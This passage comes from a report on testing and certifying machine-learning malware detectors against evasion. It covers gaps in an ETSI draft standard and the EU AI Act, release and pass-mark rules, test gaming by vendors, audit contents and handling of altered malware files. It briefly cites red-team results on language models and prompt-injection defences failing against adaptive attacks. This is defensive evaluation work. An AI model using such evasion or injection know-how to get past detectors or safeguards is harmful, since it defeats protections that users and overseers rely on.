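| AAC-09 | Role-based access to web management consoles | None |
| SU-01 | Checks that updates, including detection models, are authentic | Helps a later repair arrive intact |
| MON-01 | A record of security-critical events | No detection to record, though other entries may help investigators |
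| MON-05 | A notice when the product's protection status changes | Usually none, because the status stays the same |
| AP-02 | Recovery after a component fails or an update is interrupted | None, unless the malware crashes a component |

All six can limit the damage from an attack, but they don't make the model harder to fool. Fewer apply to products for ordinary customers. A home-use product has the medium profile, which leaves out AAC-09 and MON-05, and a scanner inside a chat application needs only SU-01 and MON-01.

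The list also omits SU-03, the requirement that would help most. It obliges vendors to update their detection databases regularly during the support period. Frequent updates are one of the main ways vendors respond to malware they have missed. The draft lists SU-03 for several other threats, such as tampered signature files, but not for evasion.

This may be partly a drafting problem. The table of threats refers to two requirements, IM-01 and IM-02, that don't exist in the main text, and a passage on risk mentions "automated and connected vehicles", which looks like a leftover from another document. According to ETSI's published change history for the draft, an earlier version went back to its authors because threats and matching requirements were missing. The entry for evasion could still improve in a later version.

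Two parts of the text could support a stricter reading. One is the security analysis, under which manufacturers need to "assess, mitigate, and validate" the listed threats, including evasion. But that analysis is in an annex labelled informative, so it doesn't bind manufacturers as the 52 requirements do, and it describes no test.

The other requirement that might cover evasion is that a product contain no component with a known exploitable vulnerability when it is released. The assessor searches public databases, including CERT notices. A published bypass like the one for Cylance might turn up in this search and, if it still worked, block the product's release. The search would find only weaknesses that someone had already discovered and publicised, and a vendor that never looked for evasive files would have nothing to declare.

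A vendor could therefore meet every requirement in the July draft even if simple changes to a file defeat its model. The standard addresses other serious risks, but a CE mark based on this text would not be evidence that a product resists evasion.

### General AI security standards

Other documents deal with attacks on machine-learning models more directly, but none of them fills this gap for antivirus software.

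ETSI's EN 304 223 sets baseline security requirements for AI models and systems in general. It requires developers to test models for security before release and recommends independent testers with relevant skills. The standard doesn't specify an attack, an attack budget or an acceptable evasion rate for malware detectors, so an antivirus vendor could meet the testing requirement with either a well-designed evasion test or a much weaker assessment.

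ETSI's technical report TR 103 910 describes methods for testing systems based on machine learning. Like other ETSI technical reports, it gives guidance without imposing requirements. Testers could use it to organise their work, but they would still need methods specific to malware, such as functionality checks.

NIST's taxonomy of adversarial attacks provides a shared vocabulary, and a test plan that used its terms would make clear how much the simulated attacker knew. The taxonomy treats evasion as a separate class of attack and discusses defences including adversarial training and randomised smoothing. It is also voluntary and sets no pass mark.

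The antivirus draft does not use these documents. Its 24 references include several cryptography standards and ETSI's drafts for operating systems and firewalls, but not EN 304 223, TR 103 910 or the NIST taxonomy. Citing EN 304 223 would be a small change, and would at least require a vendor to show that it had tested its model for security.

### Whether the EU AI Act fills the gap

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024 comes closest to a legal duty to resist evasion. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to be accurate, robust and secure, and developers must, where appropriate, address attacks that use inputs designed to make a model give wrong results.

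That duty normally doesn't apply to antivirus software, because malware detection isn't on the Act's list of high-risk uses. The nearest entry covers AI used as a safety component in critical infrastructure, such as electricity or water supply. According to the Act's introductory text, components intended solely for cybersecurity shouldn't count as safety components. The introductory text isn't binding, but it guides how courts read the law, and here it clearly supports excluding antivirus software.

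A security product that also evaluated employees' behaviour at work might count as high-risk for that reason, and Article 15 would then apply to it. Article 15 would still not apply to an ordinary malware detector, however accurate or fragile its model.

The exclusion sensibly spares defenders heavy obligations for tools that protect other systems, but it also means that the EU's explicit rule on model evasion doesn't cover a type of software that attackers have an obvious motive to evade. The European Commission has been working on guidance about how the AI Act and the Cyber Resilience Act fit together, but guidance can only interpret the two laws. A binding evasion test for antivirus products would more likely come through a revision of EN 304 619.

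## Using test results to decide on release or certification

If a tester alters a malicious file, sees the detector pass it and confirms that it still does harm, this proves that the detector has a weakness, however the tester found the file. A failed search doesn't prove that the detector has no weakness, because a different search might find one. *The Attacker Moves Second* broke 12 language-model defences, most of which had originally been reported to have attack success rates near zero.

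Vendors must use this uneven evidence to decide whether a new model is good enough to release, and certification bodies must use it to decide whether to formally approve a product. This kind of certification is different from a robustness certificate, which is a proof about particular files. Neither vendors nor certifiers can wait for proof that no evasion exists, so they need to state precisely what the test covered and agree in advance on how to act on the result.

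### What a release note or certificate may claim

No search can support the claim that a model "resists evasion". It can support a narrower statement, such as this invented one:

> On 1 December 2026, model version 8.2 missed 225 of 900 malicious files that it had detected before alteration. All 225 still worked. The simulated attacker saw only verdicts, could make up to 500 queries per file, and could add content but not rewrite code. The model ran at a 0.1% false positive rate.

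Each of these details prevents a misreading. A reader who isn't told the attacker's access and permitted changes might assume that the 25% also covers a criminal who has taken the model apart, or one who rewrites code. Without the budget, nobody can tell whether the search stopped too early. If the operating point isn't stated, a vendor could test at a low threshold, which catches more altered files, and then ship at a higher one.

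The test date matters even if the vendor never changes the model. Ponte and colleagues kept each detector's original threshold when they tested it on files collected five years after the training data. A threshold that gives 1% false alarms at release may give a different rate on later software.

The statement should also name the part of the product the lab tested. Song and colleagues found that fewer than 7% of attacks carried over between pure machine-learning detectors and commercial products, so a result for the model alone is weak evidence about the whole product.

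If no file evades the detector, the vendor can report the upper confidence limit on the evasion rate, about 1% for 300 independent files, instead of claiming success. With a robustness certificate, the vendor can make a stronger claim, but only about the exact model in the proof and the files and class of change the certificate covers.

### Three ways to decide

A certifier could set a fixed pass mark. Anisetti, Ardagna and colleagues (2023) proposed such a scheme in *Rethinking Certification for Trustworthy Machine Learning-Based Applications* and tried it on a malware detector. They checked the training data, the training process and the finished model separately. The data passed because they found no planted files in it. The process failed because it used neither randomised smoothing nor adversarial training. The model failed because it caught none of the altered samples, and passing required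 more than 95%.

A pass mark is easy to understand and treats every vendor alike. But the mark in this scheme sets no limit on false alarms, so a detector that flagged every file would pass the model check. The process check rewards two particular techniques. A monotone detector uses neither, so it would fail despite a proof that attackers can't lower its score by adding content.

A pass mark can also lead a lab to choose the wrong model. Suppose a lab had applied the 95% mark to the nine versions in *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?*, testing them on altered copies of the malware that all nine caught before the attack. One version would have passed because it let through only 3.2% of the altered files, although it detected only 31% of ordinary malware. Another would have narrowly failed because it let through 5.1%, although it detected 70% of ordinary malware.

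A detector whose true detection rate is exactly 95% will, by chance, score above a 95% pass mark in roughly half of all tests. A lab that wants the whole 95% confidence interval to lie above the mark should require at least 867 detections out of 900 rather than 855.

Vendors who update often may prefer a different rule, that a new version must be no worse than the current one on the same files. Ghiani, Angioni and colleagues (2025), in *Regression-aware Continual Learning for Android Malware Detection*, measure this with the negative flip rate, the share of files that the old model classified correctly and the new one gets wrong:

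NFR = (1/N) · Σᵢ 1[ f_new(xᵢ) ≠ yᵢ and f_old(xᵢ) = yᵢ ]

Here N is the number of test files, yᵢ is the correct label of file xᵢ, and 1[…] counts the files that meet the condition. The change in overall accuracy is the share of newly correct files minus the negative flip rate, so accuracy can hold steady or rise even when an update introduces many new errors. Ghiani and colleagues retrained Android detectors on successive three-month batches of apps and found that updates made them miss up to 3–6% of the malware, even when average performance held up or improved. With one training method, 3.4% of malware went from detected to missed at each update. Adding a penalty for changing correct verdicts cut that to 1.2%, while overall detection fell only from 83.9% to 83.1%.

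For altered files, the rule has to account for the attack's search. Angioni, Demetrio and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates*, attacked old and new image classifiers separately and counted the images on which only the attack on the new model succeeded. Even when a more robust model replaced an older one, about 2–6% of images became vulnerable. In one replacement, the share of images the model got wrong under attack fell from 41.55% to 40.65%, yet 6.30% of images became vulnerable, which means that 7.20% became resistant.

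Angioni and colleagues also found that a penalty of the kind Ghiani and colleagues used can increase errors under attack. In one case it cut errors on ordinary images from 12.89% to 5.35% but raised errors under attack from 40.65% to 84.05%. They expect similar problems in malware detection but didn't test for them. A vendor should still apply the rule to both ordinary and altered files, because passing on one doesn't guarantee passing on the other.

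Allowing no negative flips would block almost every update, so the rule needs a small tolerance. It is also useful only if the current model is already reasonably robust. If 40% of altered files evade the current model, a new model that 39% evade would pass. The rule can't be applied to a vendor's first product, which has no earlier version to compare with.

A certifier could instead require a robustness certificate for a stated class of change. The proof covers every change in that class, so the vendor gains nothing by training against the test. But the class is hard to choose. The voting detectors of Gibert and colleagues had a certified accuracy of 91.6% against insertions of up to 30% of the file's size and 88.5% at 40%, so a 90% requirement would pass the same detector at the first size and fail it at the second. A detector that met the requirement could still fail against packing or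 rewritten code.

The rules can conflict, for example when a new model cuts the evasion rate from 40% to 25% but raises false alarms from 1,000 to 3,000 a day.

| Rule | Current model | New model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Catch more than 95% of altered files | Fails, with 60% | Fails, with 75% |
| No worse than the current version | Sets the baseline | Passes on evasion, fails on false alarms |
| Robustness certificate for a stated change | Unknown without a proof | Unknown without a proof |

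None of the rules tells the vendor which of the two models will protect its customers better.

### Whether to release the new model

The vendor should first check that the new model is better at telling malware from benign files, and doesn't just flag more files. For example, a product might scan a million benign files a day, with a false positive rate of 0.1% for the current model and 0.3% for the new one. Lowering the current model's threshold until it also raises 3,000 false alarms a day would catch some of the altered files that now evade it. If its evasion rate fell to 25%, no higher than the new model's, the new model would have no advantage at that false positive rate. The vendor should also compare the two at 1,000 false alarms a day, where the new model might still be better.

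*A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) shows how large this effect can be in language models. Fable 5 looked clearly more robust than its successor, Fable 5.1, but it answered only 56.1% of a matched set of adversarial prompts, while Fable 5.1 answered 76.4%. Adjusting for this difference reduced the gap between their attack success rates from 3.7 percentage points to 2.4.

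Assume that the new model really is better and that the two detect ordinary malware equally well. If attackers send A altered files a day that the current model would have caught in their original form, the new model stops 0.15 × A more of them. Some of those would have failed anyway, because another layer of the product would have caught them. Let q be the share that no other layer would stop. The new model is worth releasing if

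0.15 × A × q × (cost of an infection) > 2,000 × (cost of a false alarm)

The table uses A = 1,000.

| Extra catches that other layers would have stopped anyway | Infections prevented per day | Infection must cost at least this many times a false alarm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 150 | 13 |
| 90% | 15 | 133 |
| 99% | 1.5 | 1,333 |

If an infection costs customers 100 times as much as a false alarm, the vendor should release the new model only in the first case, which could be a scanner on a machine that is often offline and can't use cloud analysis. A vendor with strong layers of defense behind the model should keep the current model or look for a better threshold.

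The vendor has to measure q on the complete product. A layer that stops 90% of ordinary malware might stop far fewer of the altered files that fool the model, especially if it relies on the same features as the model.

Other layers also affect how much harm a false alarm does. Suppose the model sends suspicious files to a sandbox instead of blocking them itself, as in the OBELISK chain, where emulating a file took about 8.1 seconds. The 2,000 extra files would then need about four and a half hours of computing a day, and most customers would never notice. Releasing the new model in that role makes sense even if it prevents only a few infections.

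If the model blocks files directly, the average harm per false alarm can be misleading. Two thousand warnings about obscure downloads are a nuisance, but a single false alarm on a company's payroll program could stop work for days. The vendor should check which benign files the new model flags before counting them.

Missing more ordinary malware can also reverse the decision. If 20,000 ordinary malicious files arrive each day and the new model misses an additional 1% of them, it lets in 200 extra files, more than the 150 altered files it stops.

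The benefit also depends on how persistent the attackers are. If an attacker has ten unrelated malicious programs and needs only one to get through, and each program's chance is independent, the attacker succeeds 99.4% of the time against the current model and 94.4% against the new one. The new model therefore helps much more against mass campaigns, where each blocked file reduces the harm, than against a determined attacker.

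Nobody knows A precisely, because records of real attacks omit those that succeeded unnoticed. The vendor can repeat the calculation with A set to 100, 1,000 and 10,000 altered files a day. If the answer changes, a release to some customers would give a better estimate of A than further argument.

### How vendors can game a known test

A vendor that knows the attack in advance can train its model on that attack's output. This improves the model's score but may not improve its protection against other attacks, as the drift study showed. Ponte and colleagues released all the code for *EXE-Bench*, so others can check their results, but a developer can also train against the benchmark's content-adding attacks.

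Fixed collections of altered files are even easier to game, since a vendor can add a signature for each file. They can also make a defence look stronger than it is, even if its makers never tried to cheat. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) tested defences that protect AI agents from instructions hidden in the material they read. Several that did well against a fixed set of attacks let through up to 50% of attacks adapted to them.

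Certifiers can publish the rules of the test but hold back part of its content, which makes it harder for vendors to tune their detectors to it. Vendors need to know what access the simulated attacker has, what kinds of changes it can make, its budget and how results are scored, but not the exact starting files or the code of every attack. A lab could publish some attacks for vendors to practise on and use others only for certification, replacing those regularly. Holding back attack code also keeps working tools from criminals.

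Errors in a secret test are harder for others to find. Scano and colleagues found broken apps and faulty checks in earlier Android attacks partly because the attacks' developers had released enough for others to rerun them. A vendor that fails a secret test should at least receive the files that evaded its product, and a second lab should be able to inspect the attack. The testing lab will then have to retire those files, because the vendor can train on them.

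Vendors can also retake a test until they pass by luck. If a weak product has a 5% chance of passing each time, ten attempts give it about a 40% chance of passing at least once. A public register of every attempt, including failures, would expose this.

### Why each update needs a retest

A test result applies only to the version of the model that was tested. In the study of Anthropic's models, attack success fell from 5.76% for Opus 4.8 to 2.72% for Fable 5, then rose to 8.19% for the minor update that followed. The study concludes that developers should test every version instead of assuming that robustness carries over. Language models differ from malware detectors, but the results on Android updates and image classifiers support the same conclusion.

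Each new version of a detector needs a new attack search, because the old evasive files exploit the old model's mistakes. The new version may catch all of those files and still fail against a new search. Angioni and colleagues reran the attack on each model for this reason. Replaying the old files is still useful for confirming that a repair worked.

Antivirus vendors update their products many times a day, so a full test after every change would be impractical. They could match the test to the change:

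- After an update that affects only signatures, replay earlier evasions and check for new false alarms.
- After retraining a model or moving its threshold, run the full search again.
- After adding or removing a layer, test the complete product.

The full search is feasible. One version of GAMMA took 88 seconds per file in a published comparison, so 900 files would take about 22 hours on one machine, plus time for sandbox runs. Demetrio and colleagues argued in 2022 that developers should have tools for versioning, debugging and attacking models before deployment, much as programmers test ordinary software. Vendors could put that idea into practice by starting the search automatically whenever they retrain a model.

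Anisetti and colleagues say that certification must follow a model through its life cycle. A certifier could let approval lapse when the model changes, unless the vendor submits a new result from an agreed test. An expiry date would also be sensible for models that stay the same, because malware keeps changing.

### Who should run the test

Vendors are best placed to run routine tests because they have white-box access, can test before release, and can fix the weaknesses they find. They also have a reason to choose a weak attack. An outside lab has less reason to do so, but it may depend on vendors for its income and seldom has white-box access.

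The vendor could test every version and keep the logs, while the lab repeats a random sample of the tests and adds attacks the vendor hasn't seen. If the vendor also shares the model under a confidentiality agreement, the lab can simulate an attacker who has stolen it. This kind of collaboration already happens in research. Three people at the antivirus company Avast and three at the University of California, Riverside, built MAB-Malware.

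Skilled people should also spend some time trying to evade the product by hand, because contestants in the public evasion contests discovered reusable methods that a file-by-file search is not designed to find.

### What an audit report should contain

A reader should be able to recalculate the result from the report and see what the test left out.

| Entry | Mistake it prevents |
| --- | --- |
| Product, component, version, date and settings, including whether the cloud service was available | Applying an old or partial result to the current product |
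| Attacker's access, permitted changes and budget, with the evasion rate at several budgets | Mistaking a weak attack for a strong detector |
| Source, age and families of the starting files, and the reason for every exclusion | Making the product look strong by choosing easy files |
| Threshold, false alarms and the benign files used to count them | Mistaking a suspicious detector for a robust one |
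| Files detected before alteration, working evasions, broken files, errors and confidence interval | Counting broken files as evasions, or reading a chance difference as real |
| Result of the same attack on a detector known to be weak | Trusting an attack that doesn't work |
| Files that evade this version but not the previous one | Hiding losses behind a better average |
| Who ran and paid for the test, what the vendor knew beforehand, and all earlier attempts | Overlooking a conflict of interest or repeated tries |

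The audit report should also list the layers and classes of change that nobody tested. ETSI's technical report TR 103 910, *Test Methodology and Test Specification for ML-based Systems* (2025), treats correctness, robustness and security from vulnerabilities as separate quality criteria. Reporting them separately in an audit keeps high accuracy from hiding poor robustness.

Anisetti and colleagues would store all the evidence in the certificate itself so that others can reproduce the assessment. That works for most software, but the evidence for a malware detector includes live malware. It would be more practical to publish the results and a digital fingerprint of each file, and keep the files and attack code in a restricted archive. Another lab given access to the archive could then use the fingerprints to confirm that it had received the same files.

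### Telling the vendor and the public

A tester who finds a reusable bypass should tell the vendor privately before publishing, and include the altered files and the detector's version and settings. The tester can then wait to publish until a fix is running, as Nasr and colleagues did with Gmail. Cylance did not get the chance to fix its detector before a bypass was published.

The tester and the vendor should agree on a publication date at the start. Security researchers commonly allow vendors up to 90 days to fix software flaws. Fixing a model on the vendor's servers may take only a few days, while products on customers' machines take longer because the update has to reach them. If criminals are already using the method, the tester should publish a warning sooner, with advice that customers can act on.

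Ordinary evasions don't need individual announcements, because a search may produce hundreds and most affect a single file. The vendor should receive the files, and the public report should give the evasion rate. The report can also state the class of change, the affected versions and whether a repair exists, while leaving out the steps needed to repeat the attack.

Vendors shouldn't be able to stop publication altogether. If a vendor disputes the result, the report can include the vendor's response alongside the evidence. Buyers also need to know about failed tests, since a list of only successes would make every product look robust.

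### Keeping altered files under control

Altered files are a risk because criminals could use them and because they could enter someone's training data with the wrong label. In *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type*, the evasion rate rose from 26.1% to 92.8% when mislabelled altered files made up 0.5% of a detector's training data. The F1 score on ordinary files stayed at about 0.996, so a normal accuracy test would not have revealed the damage. Correctly labelled altered files lowered the evasion rate.

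The size of the increase may not apply to a commercial product. The training data covered few malware families, and the researchers didn't check whether the altered files still worked. But even a much smaller effect would justify careful handling, because the usual measure didn't reveal it.

A lab should appoint someone to look after the adversarial files and log every copy. It should encrypt them, store them away from everyday computers, and keep each file's malicious label and the hash of its original with it. It should send vendors the files and their labels through a private channel. If a product sends suspicious files to its vendor's cloud during a test, the lab should tell the vendor which ones came from the test so that none enters the training data as benign. The lab should also keep the files off public scanning sites and agree on a date for deleting or archiving them.

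By contrast, the almost 78,000 altered files in the 2026 dataset are public, so other researchers can use them for training and testing. The risk is lower than one might expect from so many files, since most of the leading antivirus products resisted the attacks fairly well. Restricting access is safer for files that evade a current product, at least until the vendor has fixed the product.

### Whether certification should require these tests

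No general EU rule requires ordinary antivirus software to pass an evasion test, and the July draft of EN 304 619 doesn't include such a test. *Beyond the Efficiency-Efficacy Dilemma* (2026) argues that malware classifiers in the high-risk categories of the EU AI Act will have to pass adversarial robustness tests, and that current detectors are unlikely to do so without hardening. This argument applies narrowly, because the Act's list of high-risk uses doesn't include ordinary malware detection.

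Customers would benefit from a testing requirement because they can't judge robustness themselves. Two products with identical awards may differ greatly in how well they resist a persistent attacker, and a vendor that pays for hardening has no recognised way to show it. A common test would reward that effort and push vendors that have never searched for evasions to look for them before criminals do.

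Opponents of compulsory testing can argue that vendors may optimise for the test and that a pass could give customers false confidence. Small vendors would also bear proportionally higher costs. Published evidence suggests that most criminals use simpler methods than the ones researchers test, so vendors might prevent more harm by spending the money on faster updates or better behaviour monitoring.

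A badly chosen test would make these problems worse. *Beyond the Efficiency-Efficacy Dilemma* recommends continuous automated auditing, which would suit products that change often. But it also prefers lightweight, single-step attacks on a model's input because they are easy to run at scale. Angioni and colleagues note that these usually find fewer evasions than multi-step attacks. And since resistance to numerical changes may not carry over to working files, a vendor could pass such a test without making its customers any safer.

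These objections are stronger against a compulsory pass mark than against compulsory testing. A certifier could require vendors to run an agreed set of attacks on every retrained model, submit to unannounced checks by an outside lab, and publish the results with the false positive rate. Customers and insurers could then decide how much robustness they need, and a vendor would gain little by training its model to meet one threshold.

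A pass mark would be easier to defend if independent labs got similar results when testing the same product. Certifiers could check this with a small trial in which two labs each run their own search on the same version of a product, using the same 900 files, attacker and budget. If one lab reported an evasion rate of 10% and the other 40%, the result would depend more on the choice of lab than on the product.
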